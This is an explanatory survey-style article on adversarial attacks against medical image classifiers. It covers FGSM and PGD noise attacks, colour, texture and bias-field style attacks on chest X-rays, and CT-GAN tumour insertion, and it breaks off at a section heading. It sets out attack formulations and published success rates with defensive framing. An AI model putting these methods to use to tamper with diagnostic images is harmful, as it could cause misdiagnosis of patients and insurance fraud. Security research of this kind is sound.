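# Texture and style attacks on medical image classifiers, and how they differ from pixel-norm attacks

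## What pixel-norm attacks and style attacks change in an image

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning classifier's input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. In medicine, the input may be a chest X-ray, retinal photograph, CT scan or microscope slide, and the wrong answer is a wrong diagnosis. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) regard financial gain as the most likely motive because health insurance fraud is already common.

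Most published attacks on medical classifiers add faint, carefully computed noise to the image. They are called pixel-norm attacks because the attacker caps the noise using a norm, a mathematical measure of a change's size. A style attack alters brightness, contrast, colour or tissue texture. It may change every pixel much more than the noise would. Its limit is that the result should still look like an image that a clinic could have produced.

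### From pixels to a diagnosis, and back

A digital image reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers. A grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is a list of 50,176 brightness values, here on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A convolutional neural network slides small filters over this grid. Each filter is itself a little grid of weights, often three by three. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so one filter may respond strongly to a vertical edge and another to fine speckle. The responses form new grids, the next layer of filters works on those, and after many layers the network condenses everything into one number per possible diagnosis, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

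p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier outputs the diagnosis with the highest probability. If the logits are 2 for "collapsed lung" and 0 for "no finding", the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12.

A loss function, usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct diagnosis, measures how wrong the answer is. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the lung really has collapsed and 2.13 if it has not. During training, software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. This gradient contains 50,176 numbers, one for each pixel, that show how fast the loss would rise or fall if that pixel were brightened.

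### A budget for noise

The usual measures of size are the p-norms. For a perturbation δ, the list of changes to the n pixels, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the definition

‖δ‖_p = (|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_n|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance, the L2 norm. As p grows without limit it becomes the L∞ norm, which is simply the largest change to any single pixel. The L0 norm, a special case, is the number of pixels that change at all. The pixel-norm attacker then solves this problem:

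maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y the correct diagnosis, f the classifier and L the loss. The limit ε is the attacker's budget. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker may change the value of every pixel by up to ε.

The quickest way to spend such a budget is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

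x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(f(x), y))

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once, then moves each pixel by exactly ε, up where brightening raises the loss and down where darkening does. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy use a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results, to explain why such a crude step works. If the image has n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, the attack shifts the output by ε · m · n. This shift grows with the size of the image even though ε stays fixed. For a 224 by 224 image and an ε of 2/255, it is about 394 times the average weight magnitude. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because its positive and negative effects on the output cancel on average.

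Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps in place of a large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

x^(t+1) = Π(x^t + α · sign(∇_x L(f(x^t), y)))

The attack usually starts from a random point within the permitted range. At each step t, the attacker computes a new gradient and moves every pixel by a small amount α. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back inside it. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based methods would rarely do much better.

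Medical classifiers fail under attacks with very small budgets. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images. They then ran white-box attacks, which have full access to the target classifier, including its gradients. The L∞ budget was 1/255 on images scaled to run from −1 to 1. Measured on that scale, this is half of one grey step in an ordinary 8-bit file. They measured accuracy under attack, the share of all test images that the classifier still gets right.

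| Images | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Chest X-ray | 94.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Skin | 87.6% | 30.0% | 0.4% |

### Searching over settings instead of pixels

A style attacker chooses a transformation T with adjustable parameters θ and searches for the worst setting:

maximise L(f(T(x; θ)), y) over θ, subject to R(θ) ≤ r

The parameters might be a brightness map laid over the image, a shift applied to its colours, or a texture code (a list of numbers that an image generator turns into surface detail). R measures roughness or lack of realism, and r is the highest value of R the attacker will accept. Many attacks replace this hard limit with a penalty, λ · R(θ), subtracted from the loss they maximise.

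The gradient still does the work. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, place the transformation in front of the classifier and backpropagate through both, so that the gradient arrives at the parameters. For a single brightness factor c that multiplies every pixel, the chain rule gives

dL/dc = x_1 · ∂L/∂x_1 + … + x_n · ∂L/∂x_n

When an attacker can only turn the brightness up or down, the gradients of all 50,176 pixels are summed into one number, and many of them cancel. This attacker therefore needs a larger change, a more sensitive classifier or more parameters than a noise attacker, who can choose the sign of each pixel's change separately. Joshi and colleagues altered attributes such as eyeglasses and apparent age in photographs of faces, and found that their attacks grew more effective as they allowed more attributes to vary.

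*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) studies the special case in which a single function f (here the transformation, not the classifier) changes every pixel, so equal values stay equal. No value may change by more than a set amount, |f(x_i) − x_i| ≤ ε, but this ε can be larger than the limit for added noise because uniform changes are harder to see. Similar values must also change in similar ways. For example, if green pixels become lighter, yellow-green ones should too. Otherwise, f could shift two similar shades in opposite directions and leave blotches.

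Their colour version, ReColorAdv, defines f on a coarse grid of colours and interpolates between the grid points. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it cut a network's accuracy to 3.0%. Combined with other attacks, it cut accuracy to 3.6% on a network defended by adversarial training, the standard method of training on attacked images. Resistance to small noise therefore may not extend to a coordinated change of colour.

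### One grey square, altered twice

If every pixel in a 224 by 224 image has the value 0.5, brightening the image by 10% raises every pixel to 0.55. Adding noise could instead move each pixel up or down by 2/255, or about 0.0078. Each change moves all the pixels by the same amount, so its L2 distance is that amount times 224, the square root of the number of pixels (50,176).

| Change | L∞ | L2 | Pixels changed |
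|---|---|---|---|
| Brightening by 10% | 0.05 | 11.2 | 50,176 |
| Noise of 2/255 | 0.0078 | 1.76 | 50,176 |

By either distance, the brightening is more than six times as large as the other change, yet to a person it looks like a slightly different exposure. A budget of 2/255 excludes it. Raising the budget to 0.05 would allow it, but would also allow speckle of about 13 grey levels in every pixel, so no single value of ε allows the brightening while excluding such speckle. Geometric changes raise the same problem. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation is nearly invisible yet large by any p-norm.

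Some experimental evidence supports a mismatch between pixel distance and what people see. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked people to increase a change to a photograph step by step and stop when they could just see a difference. Among the 42 participants who passed attention checks, the median participant noticed PGD noise on a picture of a macaw at an L2 distance of about 1,049, with pixel values running from 0 to 255. For an even shift of all colour values towards mid-grey, the median was about 4,402.

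Spread over the 268,203 colour values in the picture, those distances come to roughly 2 and 8.5 levels per value. The noise on the grey square is 2 levels and the brightening nearly 13. As a rough guide, an attentive viewer with the original at hand might well spot both. Without the original, a viewer has no reason to think the brightening is wrong, because X-ray machines and cameras differ in exposure. Experiments with clinicians would be needed to show whether they notice such changes.

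Papers on style attacks tend to report scores other than pixel norms, such as SSIM (structural similarity), which compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two images window by window and equals 1 when they are identical. With its usual constants, SSIM is about 0.995 for the brightened square and about 0.94 for the noisy one, which reverses the ranking by norm. A flat square exaggerates the gap, because real tissue has texture that masks noise. Still, SSIM drops little under uniform changes in brightness, so a high value is weaker evidence that a style attack is invisible than it may appear. Sen and colleagues also tested SSIM, and it did not match their participants' judgements either.

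BRISQUE uses the statistics of an image's pixels to estimate how natural the image looks, without comparing it to the original. A lower score is better, but an image with a good score can still show the wrong anatomy.

### When the disease itself changes

Some manipulations add a tumour to a scan or remove one. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) distinguish these content changes from adversarial attacks, which aim to preserve what the image shows, such as whether the organ is healthy or diseased. They consider content changes the less likely threat because realistic ones are hard to make and may require large training sets.

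An earlier experiment casts some doubt on that judgement. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained image generators on relatively few samples to add lung cancer to CT scans or remove it. The software cuts a small block out of the scan, redraws it and pastes it back. Three radiologists who didn't know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour and called 94% of the scans with a removed tumour healthy. A lung-cancer screening model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered.

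When an attack changes the visible signs of disease, a classifier can read the altered image correctly and still be wrong about the patient. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) used generators to insert cancerous tissue into mammograms or remove it, and labelled each forgery to match its new appearance. The classifier matched the labels better on the forgeries than on the real images, with an AUC of 0.94 compared with 0.82. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks diseased images above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

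An attack's success rate is the share of attacked images on which it produces the intended wrong answer. For the same experiment, Zhou and colleagues report a success rate of 69.1% (251 of 363 images). They excluded 75 of the 438 test images because the classifier had misjudged them before the attack. Other papers count differently, so a success rate does not translate directly into lost diagnostic accuracy.

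A style attack must leave the correct diagnosis unchanged. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) makes this the first condition for an "unrestricted" adversarial example, one without a p-norm limit, by requiring that people give the altered image the same label as the original. The classifier must be right about the original and wrong about the altered image. People's average rating of how modified the image looks must also stay within a set tolerance of the rating for real images. In tests with 346 people, six colour-based and generator-based attacks on everyday photographs all failed this last condition.

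Changing the style of a medical image can also change its correct label, because contrast and texture are often the signs that a doctor reads. For example, darkening a lung field enough can make a faint shadow disappear. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes an attack that adjusts only the text input of an image generator, without changing the generator or the classifier. The altered X-rays had an average SSIM of 0.908. Clinicians' interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of them when the task was to detect partial lung collapse, but for only 73.8% when it covered several diseases. Ordinary variation between readings may explain some of the changes, but about a quarter is a large share, and the classifier's "wrong" outputs on those images may not be errors.

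### What an attacker must know and be able to alter

Every attack described so far requires the attacker to change the image after the scanner or camera produces it and before the classifier receives it. Hospitals send scans over an internal network to a central archive, and Mirsky and colleagues showed in an authorised break-in test that a small device on such a network could intercept and alter CT scans. Insiders can alter images without breaking in. For example, a clinic that submits its own images to an insurer's software can edit them first. Bortsova and colleagues stress that attackers with a financial interest may already work inside the healthcare system.

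Knowledge of the classifier is harder to obtain. A white-box attacker needs its architecture and weights, which a manufacturer would normally keep private. An attacker who can only submit images and see the outputs can estimate the gradient from many queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses a different classifier, called the surrogate, to make the altered image, then submits it to the target without access to the target's gradients. Bortsova and colleagues consider attacks without full access the most realistic for medicine.

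How well a transfer attack works depends on how alike the two classifiers are. Bortsova and colleagues tested noise attacks on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and lymph-node slides. Attacks transferred much better when both networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs that developers commonly use to pre-train medical classifiers. Differences in the medical training data weakened the attacks considerably, and a different architecture weakened them further. Bortsova and colleagues therefore advise developers of security-critical systems not to rely only on pre-trained architectures and public datasets, and not to disclose design specifications.

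## Why convolutional classifiers react to texture, colour and contrast

A change in brightness, colour or texture can fool a classifier only if the classifier's output depends on that property. Convolutional networks detect these properties easily because of how they turn pixels into a diagnosis. How much a network relies on them depends on its training and the kind of image.

### From filter responses to a diagnosis

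A three by three filter whose columns hold the weights −1, 0 and 1 responds to vertical edges. For an edge with pixels of 0.4 on the left and 0.6 on the right, its response is 3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6. Adding 0.1 to every pixel does not change the response, but increasing the contrast by half moves the pixels to 0.35 and 0.65 and raises the response to 0.9. The network then usually adds a learned offset and replaces negative results with zero. With an offset of −0.7, this moderate increase in contrast raises the filter's output from 0 to 0.2.

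Filters whose weights do not sum to zero also respond to plain brightness. For colour images, each filter in the first layer has separate weights for red, green and blue. A filter with positive red weights and negative green weights responds to reddish tissue of any shape.

Pooling layers shrink the grid of responses. Max pooling, for example, keeps only the largest value in each small window and so discards its exact position. Many networks finish by averaging over the whole image. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network common in medical studies, the last grid for a 224 by 224 image has 7 by 7 positions. The network averages each filter's 49 responses, and the logit for diagnosis k is a weighted sum of these averages:

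z_k = w_k1 · mean_1 + … + w_kC · mean_C + b_k

where C is the number of filters in the last layer. Averaging favours patterns that recur. A response of 10 at a single position gives an average of about 0.2, while a response of only 1 at all 49 positions gives an average of 1. A small lesion therefore needs a very strong response or a large weight to outweigh a faint pattern that covers the whole image.

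Convolutional classifiers can also use shape. A filter in a late layer combines information from a large part of the image, and it can respond to an outline if doing so reduces the training loss.

### Texture as a set of averages

The same averages give a numerical description of texture. Write F_i(p) for the response of filter i at position p, with N positions in all. The simplest feature statistics are each filter's mean and variance over the positions. The Gram matrix adds information about which filters respond together:

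G_ij = (F_i(1) · F_j(1) + … + F_i(N) · F_j(N)) / N

Suppose that filter A responds to small dots and filter B to pink, and that two images have only four positions each.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A, both images | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Filter B, first image | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Filter B, second image | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In both images, filter A has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, and filter B has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The Gram entry for the pair is (8 + 0 + 8 + 0) / 4 = 4 in the first image, where the dots are pink, and 0 in the second, where the pink lies between the dots. Rearranging the four positions in either image, with both filters' values moving together, changes none of these numbers, so they describe texture but not layout.

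Style transfer software exploits this by adjusting an image until its Gram matrices match those of another image, while keeping the deeper responses that record the layout. Some attacks on medical classifiers similarly swap feature statistics between images.

### The texture-bias debate

Style transfer also made it possible to test which evidence a network relies on. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. The network's top prediction was Indian elephant, at 63.9%, followed by indri (a lemur) and black swan. People shown images with conflicting shape and texture mostly classified them by shape. When the same architecture was trained on a version of ImageNet with altered styles, it learned to rely on shape instead, which shows that the training images caused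 at least part of the original network's reliance on texture.

The cue-conflict test became a standard, but later work has drawn attention to its flaws. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 1,280 images, which were built from 160 sources of shape and 48 of texture. A network's shape bias is n_s / (n_s + n_t), where n_s and n_t are the numbers of correct shape and texture answers. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures therefore scores 0.8, the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Many of the images are also hard to interpret. Among 88 participants, agreement about the texture class was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for shape. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they named the texture in 21% of the images and the shape in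 4%.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture in these images came with colour and pieces of contour. The texture also filled the background, which gives it an advantage in any network that averages over positions. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the object's overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its parts. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories. The table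 gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| | Outline disrupted | Parts disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |

The networks that Burgert and colleagues tested depended most on local shape, meaning the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel. Better training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when they disrupted local shape, so the architecture alone doesn't determine this dependence.

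The exact sizes of the drops should be treated with some caution because shuffling creates artificial lines between the pieces. In a control experiment, drawing the lines of an 8 by 8 grid over intact photographs cut the basic ResNet-50's score to 54%, while actual shuffling cut it to 7%. The lines alone thus account for a good part of the damage on fine grids, but not all of it. Another reason for caution is that most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence.

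The disagreement is partly about what counts as texture. Burgert and colleagues define it as fine surface detail and repetitive pattern, but the elephant skin in the earlier experiment also carried short contours, which they would count as local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that recognises objects from small pieces and needs little information about how they fit together. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when object outlines were disrupted. The re-examination undermines the stronger claim that convolutional networks have a built-in preference for surface texture over shape.

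The results from Burgert and colleagues don't completely settle the matter. They acknowledge that their filters leave some texture behind, and Kim and colleagues object that the method does not fully account for low-level texture. In Kim and colleagues' own test, with cleaner images of shapes and textures, convolutional networks recognised 63% of the textures and 46% of the shapes. But the textures came from classes such as honeycomb and the shapes from classes such as clocks, so the two figures do not show which cue the networks rely on more when an object has both.

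A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy on smoothed images could still fail badly under a texture attack. A smoothing filter removes texture without regard to the classifier, while an attacker searches for the texture change that does the most harm.

### What medical classifiers depend on

Burgert and colleagues repeated their removal tests on five medical datasets, training a ResNet-50 from scratch on each. The datasets come from MedMNIST, a public collection of standardised medical images, and cover tissue slides, blood cells, skin lesions, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy:

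relative accuracy = (A_removed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

A value of 1 means that removing the information did no harm, and 0 means that the classifier was reduced to guessing.

The medical networks depended less on shape than networks trained on everyday photographs did. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets. Smoothing texture moderately reduced performance on tissue slides and blood cells but made little difference for retinal photographs and skin lesions. It reduced performance most for networks trained on aerial and satellite images, presumably because fields and housing estates look like repeating patterns from above.

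The researchers altered the images directly, so these results show that the networks' answers depended on colour. Some of the drop may still have occurred because grey images were unfamiliar to networks trained in colour. The evidence is strongest for tissue slides and blood cells, where the networks classified more than 98% of unaltered images correctly. The retinal network classified only 57.5% correctly, so its reliance on particular features is weak evidence of what a good retinal classifier would use. Chest X-rays have no colour to remove, and the tests did not examine brightness or contrast separately.

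Pathologists and dermatologists use colour too, so a classifier's dependence on it is not a fault in itself. It is risky, however, because colour also varies for reasons unrelated to disease, such as hospitals staining their slides differently.

### Rich textures and steep gradients

Researchers have also used texture to explain why such faint noise fools medical classifiers. Ma and colleagues reported that a budget of 1/255 was enough against their medical classifiers, whereas attacks on everyday photographs often need more than 8/255. The comparison favours their conclusion, because the larger figure is for attacks that must produce one particular wrong class, while their own attacks could succeed with any wrong class. Still, having few classes does not seem to explain the medical networks' weakness. At a budget of 0.3/255, the fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy to 16.3% on a two-class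 chest X-ray task and to 3.0% on a four-class one, although the four-class network was also less accurate to begin with.

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. The first uses saliency maps, which show how steeply the loss changes with each pixel. In some medical images, the steep regions covered a much larger area than in everyday photographs and extended into tissue irrelevant to the diagnosis. Ma and colleagues suggest that rich biological texture makes the network respond to these areas. A noise attack can change each pixel separately, so a larger steep area gives it more pixels to exploit. A style attack benefits less directly, because many of the gradients cancel when a whole region brightens.

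They give more weight to their other explanation, that networks designed for ImageNet are too large for simple medical tasks. In their plots, the loss rose far more sharply around individual medical images than around everyday photographs, which means that a small change to a medical image can change the diagnosis.

Both explanations fit the observations, but Ma and colleagues did not test either one causally. Their evidence consists of maps and plots for example images, and they did not repeat the attack on images with smoothed texture or on a smaller network. They concede that texture is only part of the explanation, because everyday photographs can also have complex textures.

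Bortsova and colleagues also question how far the finding extends beyond white-box attacks. When they transferred noise from one network to another, the noise became visible before it reached its full effect. Medical classifiers may therefore be harder to attack when their weights are secret.

### Pre-training on everyday photographs

Bortsova and colleagues found that noise transfers better between networks pre-trained on ImageNet. They trained networks on the same medical images, starting from either ImageNet weights or random weights, and attacked each network with noise made on another. The noise budget was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 grey levels. The table gives the target's AUC when both networks had the same architecture.

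| | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet start, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random start, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Attack, both from ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Attack, both from random weights | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Attack, target from ImageNet, surrogate from random weights | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

An AUC of 0.00 means that the attacked classifier ranked every healthy retina as more likely to be diseased than every diseased one. The same kind of classifier held up well, with an AUC of 0.80, against noise made on a randomly initialised network. The attacker benefited from using a network that shared the target's pre-training history, but pre-training alone did not make the target fragile in this test.

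The experiment varied the starting weights while holding the medical data and architectures constant, so it shows that shared pre-training caused the stronger transfer for retinal images and X-rays. For slides, pre-training did not improve ordinary accuracy, and it reduced transfer. In a later test with much smaller training sets, pre-training slightly increased transfer for slides as well.

The reason for this is less certain. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pre-trained networks keep some features from ImageNet and therefore draw similar boundaries between diagnoses. Identical starting weights cannot be the whole reason, because the effect also appeared between different architectures. The experiment did not measure which features the networks kept, so it provides no direct evidence that shared texture or colour features made the attack transfer.

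*Adversarial-Robust Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging via Domain Assimilation* (Chen and Luo, 2024) describes a later defence that targets texture and colour. It is based on the idea that greyscale medical images differ too much from the photographs used to pre-train the classifier. Chen and Luo placed two small networks in front of the classifier. The first changes the texture of the greyscale image, and the second converts the result to a three-channel colour image. They trained all three networks together on the medical task.

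Since recolouring could distort diagnostic detail, Chen and Luo added a penalty for changes in texture. They measured texture with a grey-level co-occurrence matrix, which records how often a pixel of level i has a pixel of level j at a given distance and direction. If P(i, j) is the share of such pairs, one of the five statistics they computed from it is

contrast = sum over all i and j of (i − j)² · P(i, j)

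For stripes one pixel wide that alternate between levels 1 and 3, the contrast between direct neighbours is 4 across the stripes and 0 along them. In training, the penalty had a weight of 0.02 and the ordinary classification loss 0.98.

The adaptation appeared to help a lot on chest CT. With noise of 1/255, a plain ResNet-18 fell below 20% accuracy under three of four attacks and to about 30% under the fourth, while the adapted version kept between 60% and 90%. At 3/255, the adapted version kept about 40% under two of the attacks, while the plain network was at or near zero under almost all of them. The adaptation reduced accuracy on unattacked images by at most 1.9 percentage points on brain MRI, chest CT and chest X-rays.

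On breast ultrasound, the adaptation gave no useful protection and lowered ordinary accuracy by between 1.6 and 4.7 points. Chen and Luo blame the complex texture of ultrasound and the small dataset of 420 images. The accuracies they report are consistent with a test set of 63 images. If so, the 1.6-point gain they credit to the texture penalty amounts to one image.

In the CT experiment, the one-step fast gradient sign method did more damage to the adapted network than the basic iterative method, which takes many small steps, and as much as projected gradient descent. Bortsova and colleagues list iterative attacks outperforming one-step attacks as a basic check that a white-box test is sound, so some of the apparent protection may come from weak attacks. Even if the protection is real, extra layers of any kind might have provided it. The study therefore supports the idea of a gap between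 medical and everyday images but doesn't establish that closing the gap caused the protection. Chen and Luo tested only added noise, so their results don't show whether the adapted network would resist a change of style.

### Recognising the device instead of the disease

A classifier can also rely on a pattern that happened to accompany the disease in the training images. This is known as shortcut learning, and research on MRI, CT and X-rays has shown that networks can use traces of the scanner in this way. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested this in photoacoustic imaging, in which laser pulses make tissue emit ultrasound. They compared four devices of the same model, which differed in noise, laser energy and faulty sensors. Each device left a recognisable fingerprint in its images.

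The patient images came from two of the devices and covered 153 people with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs, and 142 healthy volunteers. Bender and colleagues first corrected the images for known faults, which removed much of the visible difference between the devices. A network could still tell the devices apart with an AUC of 1.0. When given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, it reached 0.98 with images at several wavelengths and 0.74 with a single wavelength. Traces of the device were evidently spread throughout the image, as a texture is.

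To see whether such traces affect diagnosis, the researchers varied the correlation between device and disease in the training set. They measured it with the coefficient φ, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when disease can be predicted perfectly from the device. A network trained at φ = −0.5 did well on test images with the same correlation or a stronger one, but its AUC fell steadily as the correlation weakened and reversed. It tended to classify images from one device as diseased and images from the other as healthy. A network trained at φ = 0 performed about equally well on both devices. Bias was already evident at φ = ±0.25, and at the extremes the network's predictions depended entirely on the device.

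This is strong evidence that the link caused the bias, because the researchers controlled the link's strength and the bias grew with it. A transformer, a second type of network, behaved the same way. The disease was much harder to recognise (AUC about 0.77) than the device, which probably made the shortcut more powerful than it would be in an easier task. The two devices were different versions of the same model, so the experiment cannot show how strong the effect would be between identical machines.

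Balancing the training set removed the bias in diagnosis, but the network's early and middle layers still held considerable information about the device. Bender and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could change a diagnosis by imitating another device's fingerprint.

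## Smooth brightness changes in chest X-rays

When radiation reaches some parts of an X-ray detector more strongly than others, the image grows gradually lighter or darker from one region to the next, regardless of the state of the patient's lungs. This smooth variation is called a bias field. Tian, Guo and colleagues turned it into an attack in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition* (2020, revised 2021), searching for a bias field that would make a classifier confuse pneumonia with a normal chest.

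### Why a free search produces noise

The attack starts from a common imaging model:

X^a = X · B

Here X is the clean image, B the bias field and X^a the image that the classifier receives. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so a value of 1.1 in B makes that pixel 10% brighter and a value of 1 leaves it alone. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log X^a = log X + log B

The bias field is now something added to the image, as noise is, and an attacker could apply any existing noise attack to it:

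maximise L(log X + log B, y) over log B, subject to ‖log B‖_p ≤ ε

But this problem has no constraint linking neighbouring pixels. Each pixel has its own entry in log B, and a gradient-sign step raises or lowers that entry according to that pixel's gradient alone. Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have the value 0.5 and their gradients have opposite signs. A step of 0.05 multiplies one pixel by 1.051 and the other by 0.951, which leaves them about 13 grey levels apart. Across the whole image, these differences produce speckle, which differs from ordinary adversarial noise mainly in that bright pixels change more than dark ones.

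Tian and colleagues tried this version. It fooled a ResNet50, but the "bias field" it produced looked like noise rather than the gradual shading of a real bias field.

### A brightness surface with a few hundred controls

Their solution was to stop treating the pixels separately and describe the whole field with one polynomial in the pixel coordinates:

log B_i = sum over t and l of a_tl · T(x_i)^t · T(y_i)^l

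Pixel i is at (x_i, y_i), and the coefficients a_tl set the shape of the surface. If we ignore T, a linear term in x makes the image brighten steadily from one side to the other. If x runs from −1 to 1, a coefficient of 0.2 multiplies brightness by 0.82 at one edge and by 1.22 at the opposite edge. A term in x² brightens or darkens both sides relative to the middle, and higher powers add more bends. Neighbouring pixels have almost the same coordinates, so their brightness factors are almost the same.

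T is a thin-plate spline, a smooth warp named after the way a thin metal sheet bends. The attacker moves the points of a coarse grid, and the spline smoothly shifts everything between them. The warp applies only to the coordinates that enter the polynomial, so it bends the brightness surface without moving the ribs or lungs.

The attacker adjusts the coefficients a and the grid points θ together:

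maximise L(log X + log B(a, θ), y) − λ_a · ‖a‖_1 − λ_θ · ‖θ − θ_0‖_1

The norm ‖·‖_1 is the sum of absolute values, so the first penalty pushes unneeded coefficients towards zero, which keeps the surface simple. The second penalty keeps the grid close to its undistorted position θ_0.

Tian and colleagues give the number of coefficients in a surface with terms from degree D_0 to degree D as (D − D_0 + 1)(D − D_0 + 2)/2, which is 55 for degrees 1 to 10. A 16 by 16 grid adds 256 control points, each with a horizontal and a vertical position, so the attacker can adjust 567 numbers in total. A noise attack on a 224 by 224 image can adjust 50,176, one per pixel.

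This restriction costs the attacker a lot, as the gradient for one coefficient shows:

dL/da_tl = sum over all pixels i of g_i · T(x_i)^t · T(y_i)^l

where g_i is the gradient for log B at pixel i. The weights on the g_i change slowly across the image, so the gradients largely cancel, as they do for a single brightness factor, unless they favour the same direction over a large region.

Tian and colleagues updated a and θ by the sign of their gradients in 10 steps of 0.06, so a coefficient can move by at most 0.6. But the objective sets no hard limit on how much any pixel may brighten or darken, and a coefficient of 0.6 on x alone would nearly double the brightness at one edge of the image. A tenth-degree surface can also bend several times across the chest, more than a simple fall-off in radiation would. The field resembles a natural one because it is smooth, but a real machine wouldn't necessarily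 produce it.

### What the attack did to pneumonia classifiers

Tian and colleagues used a public set of 5,863 chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "normal". They fine-tuned three pre-trained networks, which reached similar accuracies of 88.62% (ResNet50), 88.94% (MobileNet) and 87.82% (DenseNet121). These correspond to 553, 555 and 548 correct answers on the 624-image test set listed in UCF's *Chest X-Ray Images Pneumonia*. The X-rays came from children aged one to five at a single medical centre in Guangzhou, according to Hugging Face's *chest xray pneumonia*.

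For comparison, the researchers ran five noise attacks at default settings, including the fast gradient sign method and two iterative versions of it. The table shows success rates for images made on ResNet50.

| Attack | Against ResNet50 itself | Against the other two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Bias field | 38.69% | 7.57% and 14.05% |
| Noise | 100% for most attacks | about 1% at best |

When the attacker had full access to the classifier (the white-box setting), noise was far more effective than the bias field, which failed on most images. This is expected, because the bias-field attack has about a ninetieth as many numbers to adjust. Tian and colleagues describe their success rates as high, but the white-box figure does not support that.

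The bias field transferred between networks better than the noise attacks did. A plausible reason is that noise exploits pixel gradients peculiar to one network, while different networks may respond similarly to a broad band of shadow across the chest. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the noise attacks may have been too faint at their default settings for a fair comparison. Bortsova and colleagues found that noise can transfer well between X-ray classifiers when the networks are pre-trained and share an architecture.

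About six in seven bias field attacks failed even against the more vulnerable of the two unseen networks. The X-rays also came from one hospital, so the training images may have varied little in exposure. Networks trained on images from many machines might be harder to fool this way.

### Removing the smoothest terms

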